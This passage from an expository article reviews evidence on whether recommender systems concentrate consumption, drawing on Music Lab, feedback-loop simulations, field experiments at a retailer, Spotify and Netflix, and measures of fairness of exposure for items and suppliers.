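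That tendency varies with the setting. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), which adapted the design to AI-generated pictures, mentions a later Music Lab experiment in a supervised computer room that found no effect of social influence. In their third experiment, Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 older and more international participants by email. Inequality in the worlds was about as high as before, but the worlds differed less from each other. Participants in the worlds listened to an average of 7.2 songs, up from 3.5 in the second experiment, and Salganik and Watts suspected that this kept good songs from going unnoticed. Older participants also had different tastes. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, came fifth and sixth in their two worlds, but had been in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of mostly young people.

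Two theoretical papers describe conditions under which the better product wins. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* considers a population in which many people follow the crowd but a substantial number resist and choose what is best. Their choices make the better option more popular, which persuades others, until it takes the lead. The urn model behaves this way when few customers accept recommendations. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) proves that a model market that ranks products by quality almost surely ends with the best product holding the entire market. This removes luck from the outcome but produces the highest possible concentration. The proof also requires ranking products by their true quality, which a service that has only its own log has to guess.

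### A brief early boost

A service or a seller could create an early lead on purpose. In the two-product example, 70% of customers prefer W, but when the recommender always suggests the leader, B still wins permanently 27% of the time from an even start. If someone buys one copy of B before the first customer arrives, its chance of winning rises to 61%. With three such purchases it rises to 89%, although customers' preferences are unchanged.

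People resist false popularity better than the urn model suggests. In a follow-up to Music Lab with 12,207 participants, the researchers inverted the true popularity ranking, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. Real listeners hear the songs before they download them, whereas customers in the urn model accept recommendations blindly.

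Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, tested a temporary boost on shoppers simulated by a language model, each with an invented personality and daily schedule. They gave one brand of make-up remover wipes slightly more exposure for the first two rounds, then returned to the normal ranking. The wipes gained more total likes than in a run without the boost, and the gap kept widening after the boost ended. A one-off gain would have left the gap constant, so the early lead was compounding.

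The test covered only one product, however, and its brand, Neutrogena, made it a poor choice. In a separate test, Bougie and colleagues changed only the brand name, to the invented "Neutrovia", and likes after ten rounds dropped from 468 to 332. The shoppers favoured a name that presumably appeared in the language model's training text, so an unknown brand might have gained much less from the same boost.

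### Retraining on real logs

Other research starts from real logs and simulates what happens when a service retrains its model many times. An early simulation by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) used synthetic data instead. It found that the loop made what users consumed more alike and less useful to them, according to *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020).

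Mansoury and colleagues started with about a million MovieLens ratings by 6,040 users. In each of 20 rounds they trained a model, gave every user a list of recommendations, simulated the user picking a film from it, and added the pick to the data. Films ranked higher on the list were more likely to be picked. They tried a neighbour-based collaborative filter, BPR, and a list of the most popular films the user had not yet rated. With all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds, and the lists together covered fewer films. BPR, which began with fairly wide coverage, changed the most.

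The male users, who had supplied three quarters of the ratings, also influenced the recommendations that female users received. Over the rounds, the mix of genres in women's profiles moved towards that of the original population, and it moved further from its starting point than men's did.

Mansoury and colleagues also gave a short argument for why the bias should grow. Suppose that the log contains $D$ records with average popularity $P$, and that the recommended items are more popular than that by $\theta$. Adding $K$ choices from the recommendations raises the average to

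$$P + \frac{K\theta}{D+K}.$$

The next model trains on a log of more popular items, so its recommendations shift further toward popular items, assuming $\theta$ stays positive in every round. Even then, the fraction $K/(D+K)$ shrinks as the log grows, so each round adds less than the one before.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed simulation so far in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*. They used Amazon purchase records volunteered by American customers (1,021 people and 1,448 items after filtering) and listening histories from the music site Last.fm (366 people and 9,254 artists). They trained eight recommenders on the first months of data, then simulated two years of daily choices, retraining every month for 24 rounds. The adoption rate was the probability that, on each choice, a simulated user picked from a list of 20 recommendations instead of choosing without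 the recommender. They tested rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100%.

On the Amazon data, higher adoption generally meant more concentrated sales. SpectralCF, a graph model, had the largest effect. After 24 rounds, or two years, the Gini coefficient was 0.71 in the simulated market with no adoption and 0.95 in the one with full adoption. In an example from Barlacchi and colleagues, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, were 36% higher with 80% adoption than with 20%, while purchases of electrical outlets were 86% lower.

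Much of that result was visible before the loop began. In the initial accuracy tests, SpectralCF recommended 1.7% of the Amazon items, or about 25 products. If customers bought only those 25, in equal amounts, the Gini coefficient would be 0.98. The two other models with the sharpest rises in concentration, DCN-V2 and BPR, recommended 4% and 7% of the items, while the remaining five recommended between 39% and 71%. One of those five, ItemKNN, increased sales of mid-ranked and niche items. It recommends items that often occur in the same histories as a user's past choices.

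Effects on the Last.fm data were mild. Most models had their highest Gini at intermediate adoption rates, and consumption was more evenly spread under ItemKNN than under the others. SpectralCF, which covered 57% of the Last.fm artists at the start, left the distribution of listeners almost unchanged. Coverage does not fully explain the mild effects, because DCN-V2 covered only 7% of the artists and also had a limited effect. Barlacchi and colleagues point to the sparser data, in which users' histories overlap much less.

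An item's sales can also rise without many more people buying it. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), a neural model called NeuMF raised purchases by a similar proportion across the catalogue, but the least popular items gained hardly any new buyers, and the same people bought them more often.

In both datasets, the growth in concentration slowed over the rounds. In the urn model, W stops at 0.85 because half of the customers ignore the recommendation and 30% of those prefer B. Inequality in the Music Lab worlds also levelled off, and Salganik and colleagues thought that more participants would not have changed the results much.

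### Did the recommender narrow people's tastes?

Barlacchi and colleagues also tracked individual diversity, measured by how evenly each person's consumption was spread over the items they had consumed. At the end of the simulation, people who relied more on recommendations generally had more even consumption, especially on Last.fm. But consumption became less even over time in every run. Barlacchi and colleagues concluded that the apparent gain in individual diversity was illusory and that the feedback loop progressively narrows what people consume.

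The evidence does not support the second half of that conclusion. The paper reports the decline for all adoption rates tested, including zero, where nobody ever takes a recommendation. If the decline occurs there too, as the wording implies, the recommender cannot be its cause. A more likely cause is the way simulated users choose for themselves, which makes them repeat themselves with or without a recommender. Of the options they consider, 40% are the items most popular with everyone, 40% are the user's own past favourites and only 20% are random items that are new to the user.

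Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing different adoption rates at the same date. That comparison favours recommendations on Last.fm, but the results on Amazon are weaker and more mixed. The Gini is also an odd measure here because it leaves out everything a person never played. A listener who plays one artist all year gets a Gini of 0, the same as a listener who divides the year equally among fifty. Barlacchi and colleagues themselves warn that SpectralCF's improvement on Last.fm came from people spreading their attention differently over familiar artists, not from real exploration.

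The finding about aggregate concentration on Amazon is on firmer ground, because there the outcome differed between adoption rates.

### Testing the assumptions

All these simulations keep the catalogue fixed, so they leave out what happens when new items arrive. In the urn model, suppose that B has been on sale alone for 1,000 purchases when W arrives, and that 70% of customers prefer W. The recommender keeps suggesting B, and W gets 35% of new sales and never catches up. This does not describe music well, because old hits do not keep new ones out forever. Real services can limit the advantage of older items by giving more weight to recent data. Barlacchi and colleagues did something similar after the first year, when they trained only on the latest twelve months plus the original data. A changing catalogue could also strengthen the feedback loop, since new items start without any record.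 Simulations with a fixed catalogue cannot measure either effect.

The simulations differ in how much people can discover without the recommender. In Mansoury and colleagues' simulation, every new film in the log comes from a recommendation list, so a film that drops off all the lists can never return through a friend's advice or a review. This builds in some loss of variety. Barlacchi and colleagues allow independent choices, but mostly among popular or familiar items. Their market without recommendations is therefore already concentrated, and a recommender might look worse compared with a market whose customers explore more widely.

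These models also fix the number of purchases, so better recommendations can't make anyone buy more. Each customer in Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation buys exactly one item per round, and Barlacchi and colleagues copy the number of purchases from the real data. One product's gain is therefore always another's loss, whereas in a real shop a recommender may also increase total sales.

Finally, simulated users follow recommendations too readily. In Mansoury and colleagues' simulation, the chance of picking a film depends on its rank, and in Barlacchi and colleagues' it depends on the model's score for the item. Once a user turns to the list, her own taste plays no part in either simulation, so retraining mostly confirms what the previous model predicted. The urn model similarly assumes that customers accept recommendations of W and B equally often.

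Suppose instead that half of customers still accept a recommendation of W, but only a fifth accept one of B, because they can tell that it suits them less. When the recommender suggests B, W now sells with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so B can no longer hold a lead. W's share always ends near 0.85, and the Gini is always 0.35, compared with an average of 0.30 before. More discerning customers therefore remove the luck in which product ends up leading, and make the market more concentrated on average. A company can estimate how often people accept recommendations, and how much that depends on fit, by giving recommendations to some customers and withholding them from others.

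## Do real recommender systems concentrate what people buy and watch?

In August 2013 a large retailer showed recommendations to some visitors and none to others, and sales were more concentrated among those who saw them. In 2025 Netflix compared its recommender, as engineers kept improving it, with a frozen copy, and viewing was slightly less concentrated with the improved version. Both results can be right, because the retailer's baseline was no recommendations and Netflix's was an older version of its recommender. Much of the disagreement among field studies comes from such differences in baseline.

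### Compared with no recommendations

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed the 2013 trial, which is the North American field test mentioned earlier. It ran for two weeks on the Canadian website of one of the continent's five largest retailers. The retailer randomly divided 1,138,238 visitors, who looked at 82,290 different products, into three groups:

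- 876,301 people saw product pages without recommendations.
- 124,770 people saw a panel headed "People who viewed this item also viewed" (view-based collaborative filtering).
- 137,167 people saw a panel headed "People who purchased this item also purchased" (purchase-based collaborative filtering).

The panels usually showed six products. Both filters came from a standard open-source library and recommended products that tended to appear in the same histories as the product on the page. The filters used 60 days of data from the whole website, and the retailer recalculated them every three days.

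Lee and Hosanagar mainly measured concentration across narrow subcategories, such as speakers or desktop computers. For the shop as a whole, both filters significantly raised the Gini coefficient of purchases, and the purchase-based filter raised it more. They also calculated the coefficient separately for each of the shop's 16 departments. The table shows six of them, and an asterisk marks a difference from the first column that is significant at the 5% level.

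| Department | No recommendations | View-based | Purchase-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home and pets | 0.677 | 0.711 | 0.801* |
| Toys | 0.714 | 0.746 | 0.806* |
| Sports and recreation | 0.634 | 0.786* | 0.732* |
| Films, music and books | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.902* |
| Electronics | 0.724 | 0.708 | 0.776 |
| Apparel | 0.742 | 0.760 | 0.742 |

The purchase-based filter significantly raised concentration in seven departments and the view-based filter in four. Neither significantly lowered it anywhere.

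The gaps in the table probably overstate the effect, because the group without recommendations was more than six times as large as either of the others, and purchases look more concentrated in small samples. If 1,000 purchases fall at random on 100 equally popular products, the Gini coefficient is about 0.18, but with only 100 purchases it is about 0.52, since many products sell nothing by chance. This seems to have happened in electronics, where the purchase-based figure is 0.052 higher than the figure without recommendations, but Lee and Hosanagar's significance test, which reshuffles customers between the groups, gave a p-value of 0.92. They still found more concentration when they compared groups of equal size, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

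With the purchase-based filter, the subcategory with the most sales shared customers with 61 other subcategories, compared with 43 without recommendations. Its market share was 5.6% rather than 2.2%, and the top five together had 14.5% rather than 10.0%. So people bought across more parts of the shop, but they tended to branch out into the same ones, like the four listeners in the earlier example. The effect on individual diversity was inconsistent across departments, and most buyers bought only one item during the trial, so there was little diversity to measure.

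Lee and Hosanagar also report the pattern described earlier, in which niche products sell more but lose market share. Customers who bought anything bought an average of 2.56 items with the purchase-based filter, 5% more than the 2.44 bought without recommendations. Lee and Hosanagar also added up purchases per customer from the lowest-selling subcategory to the highest, and the running total was higher with recommendations at every point.

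The loss of share is better established than the gain in sales. In Lee and Hosanagar's figures, the purchase-based filter raised the share of the top quarter of subcategories from 81.5% to 84.0%, which cut the share of the other three quarters from 18.5% to 16.0%. If total sales grew by 5%, that 16.0% equals 16.8% of the old total, so the less popular subcategories would have sold about 9% less. Lee and Hosanagar do not explain why this differs from the gain in sales, but the two calculations may cover different sets of subcategories, for instance if one leaves out those without sales.

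### Amazon's links between books

By contrast, Oestreicher-Singer and Sundararajan's earlier study of Amazon, *Recommendation Networks and the Long Tail of Electronic Commerce* (2012), reported that revenue was more evenly spread in book categories where recommendations had more influence.

Oestreicher-Singer and Sundararajan used data from 28 days in 2007, when each book's page linked to five others under the heading "Customers who bought this also bought". Their program started at a popular book and followed these links until it had covered more than 250,000 titles. They calculated each book's PageRank, the measure Google originally used to rank web pages. A page's PageRank is the chance of finding a person there if she keeps clicking links at random and occasionally jumps to a random page. They compared the average PageRank of a category's books with the Gini coefficient of its revenue,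 for more than 200 categories with at least 100 books each.

Categories with twice the average PageRank had Gini coefficients about 18% lower, after adjusting for size, price and average demand. A category with a Gini coefficient of 0.75 would drop to about 0.61, and its top fifth of titles would earn about 60% of revenue instead of about 75%. But categories differed much less than that in average PageRank. One standard deviation was only about 13%, which corresponds to a Gini coefficient of about 0.70 instead of the average of 0.73. When Oestreicher-Singer and Sundararajan allowed for fixed differences between categories, the estimate shrank by more than half.

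Their explanation for the pattern is useful beyond Amazon. Recommendations make sales less concentrated if they spread attention more evenly than sales are already spread. Suppose two books sell 90 and 10 copies, and links bring in 20 more sales. If 12 of these go to the bestseller and 8 to the other book, the totals are 102 and 18, and the other book's share rises from 10% to 15%. If 19 go to the bestseller and 1 to the other book, the other book's share falls to about 9%. On Amazon, a book's PageRank had almost no correlation with its sales (0.03 on average), so the links spread attention fairly evenly.

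This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because nobody switched the links off. The links come from purchases, so a category whose readers have varied tastes might have both widely spread links and evenly spread sales. Oestreicher-Singer and Sundararajan do not claim that the links caused the difference. For firmer causal evidence they refer to a companion study, *The Visible Hand?* (2012), but it concerns how links affect demand for individual books.

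The data have two other weaknesses. Amazon did not publish sales, so Oestreicher-Singer and Sundararajan estimated them from sales ranks. They used the kind of straight-line relationship that Brynjolfsson and colleagues later found had exaggerated the tail. Their program also found books by following links, so it missed books that no other page linked to, which probably include many of the least popular ones.

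### Compared with a popularity list

A company that drops personalised recommendations usually shows something else in their place, perhaps a list of the most popular items that is the same for everyone. Compared with that list, personalisation can easily spread people's choices more widely.

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, tested this on Spotify from 18 April to 2 May 2019. Their 852,937 participants were paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. For one group, a neural network used each person's music listening and demographic data to choose the ten. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

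Personalisation raised podcast streams per user by 28.9%, from about 0.077 to 0.099. The increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. People who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer.

Holtz and colleagues then compared the mix of podcast categories, such as comedy, sport or true crime, that people listened to. Among people who played at least one podcast, individual diversity was 11.5% lower with personalised recommendations. They measured diversity by entropy, which is zero if all of a person's listening is in one category and rises as it spreads over more. Personalisation also changed who listened, so the two groups of listeners differ in more than their recommendations, but they also estimated a decline for people who would have listened either way. Differences between listeners, measured by how far each person's mix was from the average mix, rose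 by 6.0%.

Holtz and colleagues call this second result a rise in aggregate diversity, but the Gini coefficient measures a different kind of aggregate diversity. Suppose one listener plays only comedy and another plays only sport. If both switch to half comedy and half sport, each category still gets half of all listening, but the listeners no longer differ. Their measure also doesn't distinguish between a category with many podcasts and one with a single hit. The experiment therefore shows that personalisation made listeners less alike, but not how much listening the top podcasts got.

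Netflix provides a comparison by title. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated what would happen if the company replaced its recommender with simpler ones. They used 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million American users, who could choose from roughly 7,000 films and series. In their model, the appeal of title $j$ to user $i$ on day $t$ is

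$$u_{ijt} = \mathbf{a}_{it}\cdot\mathbf{b}_j + \text{bonus}_{ijt} + \varepsilon_{ijt}.$$

The first term is how well the title fits the user's tastes, which the model infers from what she has already watched. The bonus applies if Netflix recommends the title to her, and its size depends on the title and where it appears on the screen. The last term is random. Each day, the user picks the most appealing title or watches nothing.

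Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to watch them anyway, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a recommendation from the viewer's taste. To do so, Zielnicki and colleagues used exploration, which makes part of the list random by deliberately showing some items to learn how users respond. They checked their model against a separate five-week experiment. In each of eight groups of about a million users, Netflix showed more of some kinds of titles and fewer of others. The predicted and measured shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86.

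They then simulated three replacements for the current system. Engagement here means the probability that a user watches anything on a given day.

| Replacement | Engagement | Gini coefficient | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random recommendations | −16% | −0.7% | −2.5% |
| Most popular titles for everyone | −12% | −0.1% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +1.1% | +37.5% |

A popularity list raises the HHI sharply because the HHI is sensitive to the shares of the biggest titles. The number of equally popular titles that would give the same HHI drops by about 30%. The Gini coefficient hardly changes because it also depends on how sales are spread over the thousands of titles further down. Anyone who looked only at the Gini coefficient would conclude that a popularity list makes almost no difference to diversity.

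Random recommendations are the closest thing in the table to having no recommender, and compared with them, Netflix's current system concentrates viewing only slightly. But the simulation estimates users' tastes from their viewing histories, which earlier recommendations helped to shape. If those recommendations made a series famous, that fame becomes part of the series' estimated appeal. The simulation therefore can't show how concentrated viewing would be if Netflix had never recommended anything.

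### Compared with an older recommender

Matrix factorization, the vector method described earlier, was the main approach at Netflix about ten years before the study. The simulation suggests that going back to it would reduce engagement by 4% and make viewing much more concentrated, raising HHI by 37.5%. However, Zielnicki and colleagues used a basic, untuned version and point out that it does not represent any system Netflix actually used. The rise in HHI may therefore overstate how much the company's recommender has improved.

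An experiment gives a more direct answer, though over a much shorter period. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (first released in August 2026 and revised in November), Aridor, Chou and colleagues studied 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. Netflix froze the recommender for one group, while the other got the normal service, including every improvement released during that time.

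The improvements were routine engineering. Netflix changed the design and training of the models that rank titles, and adjusted how much weight it gave to actions such as playing a title, watching it for longer or giving it a thumbs-up. It also added specialised models for some parts of the app and updated the input data. None of these changes aimed to promote titles at a particular level of popularity.

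Aridor and colleagues ranked titles by their plays across both groups during the experiment, classing the top 5% as "superstars", the next 45% as the middle and the bottom 50% as the long tail. They then calculated each class's share of each user's recommendations and plays. In the group with the improved system, superstars lost share of both, almost entirely to the middle, and the long tail's share barely changed. The pattern was the same when they ranked titles using only the frozen group's plays.

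| Outcome | Improved system relative to frozen system |
|---|---|
| HHI of recommendations | −5.7% |
| HHI of plays | −1.2% |
| Distinct titles played per user | +1.2% |
| Total plays | +0.62% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

Plays changed less than recommendations, which makes sense because people also search for titles, continue series they have started and ignore much of what the service suggests. A 1.2% fall in the HHI is small, equivalent to going from 100 equally popular titles to about 101. But the experiment covers only two months of improvements to a system that engineers had already refined for about twenty years. Aridor and colleagues compare the rise in days with a play to the 4% loss in the matrix factorization simulation, and calculate that the two months of work produced a gain about 5% as large as that loss.

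People also seem to have liked what they found, on the whole. They gave 0.57% more positive ratings and completed 1.3% more titles, where completing a title means watching at least 15, 30 or 45 minutes of it on the first day (or all of it, if shorter). But the share of plays that lasted 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share of titles rated positively among those watched long enough for Netflix to ask for a rating. The ratio of positive to negative ratings did not measurably change. Users tend to like titles less the more they play, so the extra plays that the new system brought may have lowered both shares. Aridor and colleagues tried to adjust for this and could not tell whether the titles were better or worse matches on average.

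The evidence for the experiment's main result is strong, since random assignment rules out differences between the two groups of users. The cause is less clear, because the treatment combined several changes and the shift to the middle may come mostly from one of them, such as the new weights for different actions. The rise in engagement was close to guaranteed, because Netflix had already tested each change separately to check that it was an improvement.

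All the authors worked at Netflix during the project, and the company benefits from evidence that its recommender helps a wide range of titles. They report mostly relative changes, so outsiders can't see how concentrated viewing was to begin with. But they also report results less flattering to Netflix, including a lower share of titles that got a positive rating and no gain for the least popular titles.

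### Why the middle gained

Aridor and colleagues explain the result with a model that has one superstar, one middle title and one long-tail title. A viewer's enjoyment of a title is the sum of its general popularity and her personal taste for it. The recommender knows the general popularity but has only a noisy estimate of her taste, so it scores title $j$ for viewer $i$ as

$$s_{ij} = \mu_j + w_j\,\eta_{ij}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\delta\lambda_j\sigma^2}{1+\delta\lambda_j\sigma^2}.$$

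Here $\mu_j$ is the title's general popularity, $\eta_{ij}$ is the noisy estimate of the viewer's taste, and $\sigma^2$ is how much tastes vary between people. The weight $w_j$ is between 0 and 1, and grows with the amount of data on the title, $\lambda_j$, and the quality of the technology, $\delta$. When data are thin, the score depends mostly on general popularity, as with the blended click rates earlier.

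Suppose the superstar, the middle title and the long-tail title have general popularity of 2, 1 and 0. Maria's taste adds 2 to the middle title, Tom's adds 3 to the long-tail title, and neither's adds anything to the superstar. Each would therefore get 3 from their favourite and 2 from the superstar. Assume also that the noisy estimates are exactly right, that $\sigma^2$ is 1, and that $\lambda$ is 0.8 for the middle title and 0.1 for the long-tail title.

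| | Maria's score for the middle title | Tom's score for the long-tail title | Superstar's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old technology ($\delta = 1$) | 1 + 0.44 × 2 = 1.89 | 0 + 0.09 × 3 = 0.27 | 2 |
| Better technology ($\delta = 1.5$) | 1 + 0.55 × 2 = 2.09 | 0 + 0.13 × 3 = 0.39 | 2 |

The old system recommends the superstar to both of them. The better one recommends the middle title to Maria but still recommends the superstar to Tom, who would not get his favourite until $\delta$ passed 20. The superstar's fans were already getting it, so they gain nothing. Better technology therefore shifts recommendations away from the superstar, mostly to middle titles. Engagement rises because some viewers who would have turned down the superstar and watched nothing now see something they want.

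The experiment fits this account but is not a strong test of it. For their main predictions, Aridor and colleagues assume that better technology corrects more recommendations for the middle than for the long tail. The version with the formula above supports this assumption only when the technology is neither very poor nor very good. Improving a poor system mostly helps the superstar's fans find the superstar, while improving a nearly perfect one helps the long tail more than the middle, which has little left to gain. Aridor and colleagues place Netflix between these extremes because its system is mature, but they did not measure where it stands.

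Zielnicki and colleagues' model provides some further support, though it is not an independent replication, because the two papers share several authors and both use Netflix data. They compared the chance that a user watches a title Netflix recommends to her with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference arose because the recommended users were already more likely to watch, and 7% because a recommendation raises anyone's chance. The remaining 42% arose because Netflix picked people on whom a recommendation had an unusually large effect. This targeting effect was largest for moderately popular titles. The most popular titles appeal to nearly everyone, so there is less to gain from choosing the audience, and the least popular may be too niche to target well.

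### Reconciling the results

| Study | Compared with | Concentration measured over | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar | No recommendations | Product subcategories and products | 2 weeks, 2013 | More concentrated |
| Oestreicher-Singer and Sundararajan | Categories with less influence from links | Books within a category | 28 days, 2007 | Less concentrated, but not a causal estimate |
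| Holtz and colleagues | Popularity list | Podcast categories | 2 weeks, 2019 | Listeners less alike |
| Zielnicki and colleagues | Simulated popularity list or matrix factorization | Films and series | 35 days of data, 2025 | Less concentrated |
| Aridor and colleagues | The same system, frozen | Films and series | 60 days, 2025 | Slightly less concentrated |

Whether a recommender concentrates viewing depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that without recommendations, viewing on a service is as concentrated as if it were split equally among 100 titles. With a popularity list the equivalent number is 60, and with the current recommender it is 90. The current recommender then raises the HHI by 11% compared with no recommendations and lowers it by 33% compared with the popularity list. The first comparison matters to a film-maker who wants to know whether recommendations have reduced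 her audience, and the second to a manager choosing between two versions of the home page. Netflix's experiment doesn't provide the first comparison, because both groups had a personalised recommender.

A site without recommendations is not neutral, because the retailer's customers could still arrive through advertisements or search, which may also favour popular products. Lee and Hosanagar used an empty panel as their baseline, rather than a bestseller list, because they knew of no retailer that showed globally popular items on individual product pages. A blank page would be a strange baseline for Netflix's home page, which has to show something.

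The systems also differ in age and sophistication. The retailer used a standard filter with default settings, and the firm that ran its trial told Lee and Hosanagar that nearly all its clients with recommenders used similar designs. The Amazon links and Spotify's 2019 podcast model are also older systems. None of the three studies is a good guide to what large streaming services do now, though smaller shops may still use something close to the retailer's filter.

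The size of a catalogue matters because it affects how much data there is per item. The retailer's customers viewed 82,290 products during the trial but bought only 12,976 of them, so more than four fifths had no sales. A filter with so little data will tend to recommend whatever has already sold. This may also be why the purchase-based filter concentrated sales more than the view-based one, since it had about 41,000 purchases to learn from while the other had millions of page views. Lee and Hosanagar suggest other reasons, such as customers trusting what people bought more than what they looked at.

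Netflix is at the other extreme, with an American catalogue of about 7,000 titles, all of which it chose to license or produce. Even the bottom half consists of professional films and series, whereas Amazon also sells self-published books and some video sites let anyone upload home videos. Unlike shoppers, subscribers can also try an unfamiliar title without paying extra. Aridor and colleagues expect similar results on other services where recommendations matter, items are free to try and the system is mature. Where most items have almost no data, their model predicts that those items will benefit little.

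The level of measurement can also hide changes. The retailer's sales could become more concentrated in comedy films while spreading over more comedies, and a Gini coefficient for subcategories would show only the first change. Lee and Hosanagar checked individual products and found even larger increases in concentration, though the problem of small samples is worse at that level.

Finally, the experiments could not show much of the feedback loop, because they were too short and their designs largely excluded it. Spotify chose its podcasts from data collected before the trial and never updated the selection. The retailer recalculated its filters only a few times, using data from the whole website, where more than three quarters of visitors saw no recommendations. Netflix kept changing its system for 60 days, but both groups chose from the same catalogue, which included hits that years of earlier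 recommendations had helped to create.

Randomly assigning users measures a recommender's effect in a market where some items are already popular. The urn model and Music Lab instead concern how a recommender or a visible ranking helps determine which items become popular. To measure that on a real platform, a company would have to start with items nobody had seen and train each group's recommender only on that group's choices, just as each Music Lab world kept its own download counts.

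## Who is treated unfairly when unpopular items are not shown?

Concentration is unfair only if it gives someone grounds for complaint. If most people love the same few songs, a service that plays those songs may be treating everybody well. But a musician's song may get a small fraction of the exposure of another song that listeners like about as much. A listener with unusual tastes may get worse recommendations than other subscribers who pay the same price. And much of women musicians' work may be among the songs the service hardly ever shows.

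*Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (2018) uses the terms "P-fairness" for fairness to producers and "C-fairness" for fairness to consumers. The two can conflict. Recommending an obscure jazz record to everyone would help the musician but irritate most listeners. Promoting obscure records would also do nothing for female musicians if all of those records were by men.

### How much exposure is fair?

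Exposure is unequal among suppliers (the sellers, artists, publishers and video creators who provide the items). *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.87 for recommendations that a model from the music service Deezer made using Spotify playlists. Songs that were common in the playlists got more than their proportional share of recommendations, and many rare songs got none. This is unfair only if the songs deserved more equal exposure, so judging it requires a standard for how much exposure a song should get.

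The simplest way to measure exposure is to count users. In Mansoury's (2021) thesis, *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems*, an item that appears on the lists of 2 users out of 100 has an exposure of 2%. Most other work also takes position into account, often with the formula

$$\text{exposure at rank } k = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+k)},$$

which gives 1.00 for the top slot, 0.63 for the second and 0.50 for the third. If a service varies the order between visits, an item's exposure is its average over those visits.

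Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, set out competing standards. One is equal exposure, where two groups of items get the same average exposure regardless of their relevance (the share of users who would find an item worth having). Another is exposure in proportion to relevance:

$$\frac{\text{exposure of A}}{\text{relevance of A}} = \frac{\text{exposure of B}}{\text{relevance of B}}.$$

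Suppose A has a relevance of 0.80 and B has 0.79, and the service has two slots. The last column of the table measures what users get as the sum of each item's exposure multiplied by its relevance.

| Order | Exposure of A | Exposure of B | Relevance-weighted exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always first | 1.000 | 0.631 | 1.2984 |
| A first in 51.4% of visits (proportional) | 0.821 | 0.810 | 1.2966 |
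| A and B alternate (equal) | 0.815 | 0.815 | 1.2966 |

Alternating reduces relevance-weighted exposure for users by about 0.14%. If people click on an item whenever they look at it and it appeals to them, 10,000 visits produce nearly 13,000 clicks, and alternating reduces that total by 18. The effect on suppliers is much larger. B gains 29% in exposure and A loses 18%.

Singh and Joachims give a similar example with job applicants. Three men have relevance of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 to employers, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men on top, with an average exposure of 0.71 against 0.39 for the women. So the women get 45% less exposure for being 0.03 less relevant on average. (Singh and Joachims say 30%, which is roughly the difference between the two averages, not the ratio.)

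The two standards almost agree when items are nearly tied in relevance, but they differ when the gap is wide. If B's relevance is only 0.20, alternating the two items makes the ranking 12% less useful to users. Under the proportional rule, A should get four times B's exposure, but with two slots it can get at most 1.6 times as much, so B, the weaker item, gets too much.

Singh and Joachims also consider a rule that each group's clicks be proportional to its relevance. For single items, this rule requires equal exposure, because clicks equal exposure times relevance.

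Equal and proportional exposure each depend on a view about merit. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, connects equal exposure with the belief that the groups are equally good and that measured differences come from earlier disadvantage. Proportional exposure accepts measured relevance and corrects only for how ranking position exaggerates it.

### Taking turns

No single ranking can treat two equally good items equally, because only one of them can be at the top. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, therefore apply the proportional rule to a whole series of rankings:

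$$\frac{\sum_{l} a_i^l}{\sum_{l} r_i^l} = \frac{\sum_{l} a_j^l}{\sum_{l} r_j^l},$$

where $a_i^l$ is the attention that item $i$ gets in ranking $l$ and $r_i^l$ is its relevance there. An item that gets too little attention today can move up tomorrow. Equal attention is the special case where every item has the same relevance. Biega and colleagues suggest it for a list of election candidates, or when people suspect that the relevance scores are biased and cannot correct them.

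One measure of unfairness rescales attention and relevance to the same total and adds up the differences between them over all items. It uses differences because the ratio of attention to relevance is undefined for an item with no relevance, as *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) notes.

Biega and colleagues tested the idea in simulations with Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as the measure of relevance. In one test, they repeated the same search 20,000 times and assumed that the top listing got all the attention. When they always sorted by rating, unfairness grew by the same amount with every search. When they could reorder the listings freely, it returned to nearly zero each time all the listings had had a turn at the top. In Geneva, that takes 1,728 searches, one for each listing, so a host could wait a long time for attention to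 even out.

Airbnb was also an easy case for evening out attention, because guests' ratings cluster near the maximum and swapping listings with similar ratings barely lowers the quality of the ranking. On data from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, each author appeared in only a few rankings, and evening out attention took longer. Many musicians would have the same problem.

### Do users with niche tastes get worse recommendations?

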